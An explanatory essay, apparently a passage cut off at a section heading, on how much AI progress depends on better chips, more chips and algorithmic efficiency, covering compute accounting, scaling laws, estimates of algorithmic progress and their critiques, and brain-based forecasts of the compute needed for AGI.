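# Whether AI progress can continue without ever-better hardware

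## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes a great deal of calculation, and so does using it. Developers can buy more chips, buy better ones, or find methods that need less calculation. For the past decade they have done all three at once, so it is hard to tell how far AI would advance if one of these sources of progress stopped. The answer affects forecasts of when AI will match people at intellectual work. It also matters to chipmakers, whose revenue depends on developers wanting ever more calculation.

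Two claims are in dispute. The first is that efficiency breakthroughs make bigger hardware less valuable. If a better method will soon do with a few chips what now takes a warehouse of them, the warehouse is a poor investment. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized this idea in January 2025 with a cheaply trained model. The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes a version of the argument in *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, recounts some of her evidence: language models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) outperform others with 176 and 180 billion.

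The rival claim is that more complex future systems will still depend on hardware advances, because efficiency gains make existing capabilities cheaper, but each new advance costs more than the last. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that computing power will remain important. The two claims are partly compatible. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect any fixed AI task to become far cheaper, but also warn that more advanced systems "might require much more compute".

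### Better chips, more chips, more compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers usually count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on a chip. FLOP/s is the number of steps per second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the accounting identity that links compute to hardware:

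compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

In guidelines for its AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the identity to a language model trained with 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 percent utilisation, this is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s for the older A100. The same training run would still be possible on A100s, but at the same utilisation it would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, which means more than three times as many chips or more than three times as long.

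So "does AI progress need better hardware?" contains three questions:

- **Does progress need better chips?** A developer with only A100s can match one with H100s by buying enough of them, if it can afford the chips and the electricity.
- **Does progress need more chips?** A developer could keep the number of chips constant and get its extra compute from faster models of chip.
- **Does progress need more compute at all?** Perhaps better methods alone would be enough, on the chips that developers already own.

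Whether AI progress needs better chips and whether it needs more chips are separate questions, but evidence on one is often used to answer the other. A laboratory that trains a strong model on outdated chips has shown that the model didn't need the newest chips, but it may have used a large number of old ones. The difference matters a lot to chipmakers, because AI developers who don't need better chips could still buy enormous numbers of existing ones.

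Better hardware and more hardware are also harder to separate than the identity suggests. Thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange data, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the time this takes can come to dominate as models grow. Ten slow chips are then a poor substitute for one that is ten times as fast. Hardware and method are hard to separate too, because some gains depend on both. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits per number typically doubles a chip's speed, but this requires a chip built for the shorter format and a training method that tolerates the lost precision.

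### Counting the compute in a model

In training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the use of the finished model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The compute for training follows from two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, and this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much again. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N per token, and over the whole training run

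C ≈ 6ND

The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters (N) and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens of a long text to one another, but this amount is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the network processes each token, so N counts only the parameters active for that token.

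A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Another model in the Commission's guidelines has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the 3.8-billion-parameter model, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1.7 times as much compute. So when a small model beats a big one in Hooker's comparisons, the reason may be partly better methods and partly a longer training run.

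Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 3.8-billion-parameter model takes 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP, or less than a hundredth of a second on an H100 at peak speed. Since training uses 6ND FLOP in total, inference overtakes it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

Developers can also trade training compute against inference compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts Villalobos and Atkinson's hypothesis that a model with half the training compute can perform equally well if it gets twice the inference compute. A smaller training run is therefore weak evidence that a system needs less compute overall.

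What does the compute buy? The usual yardstick is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models and found a regular relationship, now called a scaling law: the loss falls as a power of compute. When developers divide the compute well between parameters and data, the exponent is about 0.05:

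L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The law is a fit to data, and it is useful mainly because it holds over many orders of magnitude. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this lets researchers use models trained with little compute to predict the performance of one trained with much more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which more compute cannot push the loss, and treats the exponent as varying between experimental set-ups.

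Because the exponent is so small, lowering the loss through compute alone takes a lot more compute, and a small improvement in method can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. If a new algorithm lowers the loss by 5 percent on the same hardware, a developer using the old algorithm would need about 2.8 times the compute to match it. A large efficiency figure can therefore correspond to a modest change in what a model does. The loss is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that measured performance improves continuously, while an ability such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly.

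### Effective compute

To put money, chips and methods on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × efficiency gain

Price-performance is the compute a chip delivers per dollar, so multiplying it by spending gives physical compute in FLOP. A chip that is twice as fast at twice the price doesn't improve price-performance, although it may make a large cluster easier to run. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result has fallen since some starting date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a simple example: if each year's methods reach a fixed performance with half the compute needed the year before, effective compute doubles every year even without new chips.

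Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast each factor grows. Compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. They put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year. The product of the three rates is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

They stress that every factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite puts the efficiency gain for recent models at sixfold a year, which would double the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3-fold for price-performance, which would bring the total to 9.75. Researchers disagree most about the efficiency gain.

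Because the factors multiply, we can easily calculate how much growth would remain if one or more of them stopped growing. The table uses the unrounded rates in *From AGI to ASI*. The hundredfold and millionfold targets are arbitrary.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to 100× | Years to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and efficiency | 11.25× | 1.9 | 5.7 |
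| Spending and efficiency; chips stop improving | 7.5× | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Price-performance and efficiency; spending stays flat | 4.5× | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Spending and price-performance; methods stop improving | 3.75× | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Efficiency alone | 3× | 4.2 | 12.6 |

At these rates, a halt in chip improvement would delay a millionfold increase by a little over a year, and a halt in all growth of physical compute would more than double the wait. But this assumes that the remaining factors keep improving at the same rates, which is doubtful. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. If a developer stopped adding compute, its efficiency gains might also slow.

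### Catch-up and the frontier

The efficiency factor is also limited because it measures only catch-up. Researchers choose a result that somebody has already achieved and calculate how much less compute now reaches it. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Those figures don't show what it costs to be the first to build something better, as with a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date), which has no earlier model to catch up with.

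Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, so the richest developers advance too. If everyone has the new method, the developer with the most compute keeps the lead, except on tasks with a performance ceiling. For example, accuracy at reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent in the early 2000s, and more compute barely improves it.

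Genewein and colleagues' projection of falling costs is a case of catch-up. Even with no growth in spending, they expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Many more people could then use today's AI, but the lower cost would not by itself produce a system that can do what no system does now.

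Compute can look more or less important within a single dataset, depending on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) breaks down the sources of improvement on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the top-scoring models, the share of performance explained by scale rose over time from 77 to 88 percent. Among the smallest models able to reach a given score, the importance of scale fell by 26.6 percent.

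Catching up to the frontier with little compute does not settle whether the frontier itself can advance with little compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms its GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. This is evidence that the frontier can advance without more training compute, but it leaves open how much compute moved from training to inference.

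### Where the bar for AGI sits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Many writers define it differently. Genewein and colleagues, for example, require only roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They set a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence, which would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between the two.

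How much hardware matters depends partly on how AGI is defined. Suppose that a modest definition requires 100 times today's effective compute and a stricter one requires a million times, though nobody knows the real figure for either. At the rates in the table, efficiency alone would meet the modest definition in about four years, a little over two years later than all three factors together. For the stricter definition, the delay grows to about seven years, and the forecaster has to assume that methods keep improving threefold a year for more than a decade.

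Effective compute may also be the wrong measure of what is missing. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, and they list continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use, as one of the missing ingredients. Such gaps are harder to ignore under a definition that requires the full range of human work than under one that requires most of it.

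Finally, some definitions of AGI require only that one such system exist, while others require AI to do much of the economy's work. For the second kind, inference matters at least as much as training. A hypothetical AGI with 100 billion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per copy, about a fiftieth of an H100's peak speed. A hundred million copies, enough to stand in for a large national workforce, would need about two million H100s at full utilisation, and several times as many at the utilisation chips usually reach.

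## 2012 to 2023: dividing the credit between chips and algorithms

Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI made an early measurement of catch-up in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They retrained AlexNet and a number of later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded when in training each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. The threshold was including the correct label among the top five guesses for 79.1 percent of the test photographs.

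AlexNet needed 90 passes over the training photographs, at 0.77 billion FLOP per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion FLOP. The ratio is

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Most of this 44-fold gain came from needing fewer passes. For ShuffleNet, which held the record in 2018 with a 25-fold gain, using less computation per pass contributed slightly more than needing fewer passes.

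Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) points out that people often simplify this to a doubling of computing performance. Over seven years, Moore's law gives 3.5 doublings, or about an 11-fold gain. The gain from better methods in reaching AlexNet-level accuracy was about four times as large.

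The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain. Progress also varied by task. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

On balance, they thought the 44-fold estimate was too low because it starts with AlexNet. Matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 might have taken vastly more compute, but nobody observes that saving. They suggested that the gains behind a new capability could be 100-fold or more. If so, measuring how much less compute it takes to match an old result understates what better methods contribute at the frontier.

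### From one threshold to a fitted curve

A single performance threshold is an unreliable basis for estimating the rate of algorithmic progress. Old methods can reach a low threshold with a little extra compute, so new methods seem to add little, but they might not reach a high one with any realistic amount of compute, which makes new methods seem to add almost everything. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halves in less than a month.

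Researchers at Epoch AI fitted one equation to about a hundred image classifiers, with accuracy depending on compute, data and year of publication. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, attributes roughly 45 percent of progress in image classification to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to data.

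Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied this approach to language. They gathered over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and could use the about 231 that had a known date, parameter count, training dataset size and test score. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English.

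Their starting point is a scaling law that gives the loss L in terms of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods work as if they enlarged both N and D by a constant percentage every year. For a model published in year Y, with Y₀ as the reference year, they replace N and D with

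N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

A model from a later year then has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size, and the rates a and b express that improvement as an equivalent increase in size. To find them, the researchers estimate how fast the loss terms fall with time and how fast they fall with size, and divide the first by the second. (In practice they leave out E, which their data could not pin down. Including it barely changes the result.)

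For parameters, the estimates are 0.004 for time and 0.068 for size, so a is about 0.06 a year. For data they are 0.036 and 0.040, so b is 0.90. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to 0.96, and the doubling time for effective compute is

ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled versions of the data and got a median doubling time of 8.4 months for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually quote these figures as "8 months" and "5 to 14 months". At the median rate, efficiency rises about 2.7-fold a year.

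The sum of the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone. Neither differs significantly from zero, and resamples that raise one estimate lower the other. The separate estimates are therefore not good evidence that nearly all progress came from better use of data.

### How 8 months becomes 22,000-fold

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their equation. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months for efficiency. Their best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain, is based on this rate and equals 14.4 doublings over 112.5 months, or 9.4 years.

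The paper counts from 2014, the date of the oldest model in its data with known training compute. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, but doubling every 8 months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. The table applies several doubling times to the paper's 112.5-month period.

| What doubles | Months per doubling | Doublings | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (Moore's law) | 24 | 4.7 | 26 |
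| Efficiency, slow end of the interval | 14 | 8.0 | 260 |
| Efficiency, main equation | 8.4 | 13.4 | 11,000 |
| Efficiency, ten best equations | 7.8 | 14.4 | 22,000 |
| Efficiency, fast end of the interval | 5 | 22.5 | 5.9 million |
| Training compute | 6 | 18.8 | 440,000 |

From 2012 to 2023, algorithmic efficiency improved faster than Moore's law, even at the slow end of the estimated range of doubling times. But the total gain is very uncertain, because a change of just over half a month in the doubling time is enough to double it, and the full range puts it anywhere from hundreds to millions of times.

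Ho and colleagues also warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Early researchers never trained their models with enough compute to match modern ones, so the headline figure is an extrapolation. When Ho and colleagues looked directly at how much less compute later models needed to match three particular systems, they found halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months.

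### Compute's growing share

Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold, equivalent to doubling every six months for ten years. Combined with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, this gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Training compute contributed about 20 of the doublings and efficiency about 14, so compute accounts for a little under 60 percent of them.

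Better chips account for only a small part of the credit given to compute, though. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 26. Compute per dollar grew somewhat faster, about 45-fold in 9.4 years at the 1.5-fold yearly rise given earlier. The remaining factor of 10,000 to 20,000 came from bigger budgets, which paid for more chips and longer training runs. On these figures, better methods and more spending each contributed far more than better chips did.

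We can divide the credit by effective compute or by improvement in the models' scores. With scores, each factor's contribution depends on whether we give an old model more compute first or better methods first. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. By this measure, larger models and datasets produced 60 to 95 percent of the gains, and better algorithms produced 5 to 40 percent.

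Algorithms accounted for 41 percent of the improvement from a 2012 language model to a 2016 one, but only 11 percent from the 2016 model to OpenAI's GPT-3, which the study dates to 2021. When the researchers estimated separate rates of efficiency gains before and after various cut-off dates, the later rate was, if anything, slightly faster. This counts against two possible explanations for the falling share, that researchers were running out of good ideas or that nothing after 2017 mattered as much as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Either would have slowed efficiency gains in later years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

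Besiroglu gave a simpler explanation to CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, saying that algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster. The shares are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher not involved in the study, told the laboratory that compute would remain the main source of progress as long as budgets rose at least fourfold a year, but that algorithms could overtake it if spending slowed.

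### What the estimate takes for granted

By 2024, the working estimate was that efficiency rose about threefold a year, and people forecasting AGI relied on it. The estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues left out later stages, such as training a model to follow instructions, and techniques that make a finished model reason step by step. They also excluded models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They could not separate better algorithms from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" in their title includes both.

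They also assume that efficiency depends only on the date. In their equation, a method that saves half the compute in a small training run also saves half in a huge one. Anson Ho raised a puzzle about this in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). To measure progress from 2020 to 2024, we could ask how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the 2024 results, or how much less the 2024 methods would need to match the 2020 results. If the savings change with scale, the two answers differ.

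Time may also be a proxy for the compute that researchers use for experiments. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argued that "algorithmic" progress is really just compute.

Finally, the equation uses the same software quality for every laboratory at a given date. This is untrue, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that it can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low. If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, for example, the fit attributes their whole advantage to data, because the equation includes dataset size but not differences in methods. The fit therefore overstates the effect of extra data. Each year's improvement then looks equivalent to only a little extra data, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

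The opposite is also plausible. A laboratory with excellent methods may already be ahead of its rivals and see no reason to pay for more data. Its strong results with a modest dataset would then make data look less useful than it is, and the estimate would be too high.

Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the error could be, using the real dataset sizes and dates but an invented true rate of 45 percent a year. The standard fit gave 16.5 percent when better methods tended to go with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 percent when they tended to go with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

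In experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that they may have overstated the rate about ninefold. Because growth compounds, a ninth of that rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, well below the 26-fold gain from Moore's law.

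That is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had already offered one. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. I would not correct the estimate by the ninefold figure, but it does show that the interval of 5 to 14 months was too narrow, because resampling the same models cannot reveal an error that affects all of them.

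Ho agrees that the assumption of equal software is false, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* he calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Researchers have since revised the 2024 account. Epoch AI now gives the threefold yearly gain an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tie most of the 22,000-fold gain to the growth of compute.

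## 2020 to 2026: estimates of the compute needed for AGI

To predict a date for AGI from the growth rate of effective compute, forecasters also need to know how much compute AGI requires. They can't measure this because nobody has built AGI. The human brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so the most influential estimates start from the amount of calculation a brain performs.

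### How much a brain computes

Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts for the report. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He set out his main calculation in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

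A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals therefore cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each one:

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per signal) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Scaling up from a single part of the brain gives a much wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain, while recent neural-network models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

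These are estimates of how much compute would be enough. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which tells a builder how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the minimum needed. The right software may also be very hard to create.

An H100's peak speed is almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so on Carlsmith's central estimate one chip can calculate as fast as a brain. It might still lack the memory, since storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes and a standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Training a model also takes far more compute than using it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

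### Cotra's six anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI as AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. This isn't quite the same as AGI, though people often treat her dates as AGI forecasts.

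| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
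| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra left the last 10 percent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

For the neural-network anchors, she multiplied three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra put the first factor at 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The seconds per data point are the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a business. The three versions are so far apart because ten times the horizon means ten times the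 compute, and Cotra thought anything from a second to several years was plausible.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but reduces the model to 750 million parameters, on the reasoning that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system as simple as a nematode worm's (10⁴ FLOP/s). Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

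Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, even though a range of thirteen orders of magnitude looks useless for forecasting. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. The evolution anchor isn't a strict upper limit, however, because Cotra assumed that developers would have suitable training environments, and simulating those could also take a great deal of compute.

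### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

The lifetime anchor starts from a single multiplication. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand H100s at peak speed would do the same amount of computation in under 12 days. Steven Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* cites Cotra's estimate that it would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

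Developers passed this figure years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵, or 40 lifetimes' worth. Neither is an AGI, so the methods behind them get less general ability out of each FLOP than a brain does. A better method might match the brain, so AGI might not need more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

It also doesn't refute Cotra's version of the anchor. She didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, so she raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, before using it. One reason was that AI systems need far more practice than people. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Another was that human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Babies may also start life with useful knowledge from evolution. Cotra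 then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built such a valuable system if it were that cheap. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

A fair test must account for efficiency gains since 2020. If efficiency tripled each year, Llama 3.1's training compute in 2024 was equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020, three times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor before the market adjustment. This is evidence against using the lifetime anchor for conventional neural networks, though Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5 percent. It has little bearing on how much compute a quite different learning method would need.

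### From a requirement to a date

To convert FLOP requirements into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI described in a 2022 guide to her report. Better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the richest country's GDP. Cotra then compared how much compute developers could afford each year with the distribution of possible requirements, and estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052.

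In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that even this now looks late, and that her main mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. She had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize for it directly, as they can for a narrow benchmark, and she wrote that this was the part of the model she had researched least. She estimated an efficiency gain of about 30 percent a year, while later estimates gave 200 percent.

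Alexander draws on John Crox's review of a later version of the model, built by the researcher Tom Davidson. According to the review, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

A rough calculation reproduces the effect. The table starts from the about 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it grew at a constant rate. The last column assumes that physical compute grows 3.6-fold and efficiency tenfold each year. The tenfold figure is the current best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and it also covers training after pretraining.

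| Anchor | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year | 36× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 | 2025 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 | 2027 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 | 2032 |

The growth rate matters more than the choice between neighbouring anchors. Moving from a short to a medium horizon multiplies the requirement by 3,000 but adds only about three years at 10.7-fold growth. This supports Alexander's diagnosis, but it also makes his revised date subject to all the uncertainty about efficiency. Epoch AI's 80 percent range for efficiency gains runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and the upper part is hard to reconcile with Cotra's anchors. At tenfold a year, developers would have passed the short-horizon requirement in 2025. Either that requirement is too low, or some of the measured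 gain doesn't carry over to general ability.

In the middle column, physical compute covers about six of the roughly eleven factors of ten to the medium-horizon anchor, and efficiency covers the other five. So hardware is still important, even though Cotra was wrong about efficiency. If much of the efficiency gain itself depends on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, hardware's share is even larger.

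Alexander also thinks the evidence rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI agents already complete tasks that take people hours and AGI hasn't arrived. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. But METR measures task length, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience per unit of feedback during training. Language models get most of their pretraining feedback one token at a time. If they can still do a day's work, the skills they learn this way carry over to longer tasks better than the medium and long anchors assume.

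The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its December 2025 timelines model on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, rather than on the brain. The group extrapolates this length and treats effective compute as the input that drives it. It estimates that effective compute grew 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months apart. That is about 45-fold a year, closer to the table's last column than to the middle one. According to Alexander, the team guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

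### Could AGI run on very little hardware?

Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might carry over to AI, thinks most of these numbers are far too high. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), he argues that AGI will probably come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, and that it could train and run on very little hardware. A small group might then build AGI without a giant data centre.

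The brain is good evidence that this is possible. Cotra's main reasons for raising the lifetime figure concern the inefficiency of present methods, and Byrnes is describing a different method. Her argument from the market is also weaker here, because companies can't use an algorithm they don't know, however much they spend. If Byrnes is right, the chips that already exist would be enough for AGI, and better hardware would mainly allow more or faster copies.

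Byrnes has made a good case that AGI on little hardware is possible, but there is not much evidence that it will come before AGI that needs far more. The best reply is that an algorithm that needs little compute to run may still take a lot to find. Evolution's search was enormous, and AI companies already use most of their compute for research and development. Cotra also doubted that researchers could soon design anything as compact as the genome without understanding how genes build a brain. Large networks trained on large datasets have produced the major advances since 2020, and no brain-like alternative has caught up with them.

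### The data gap

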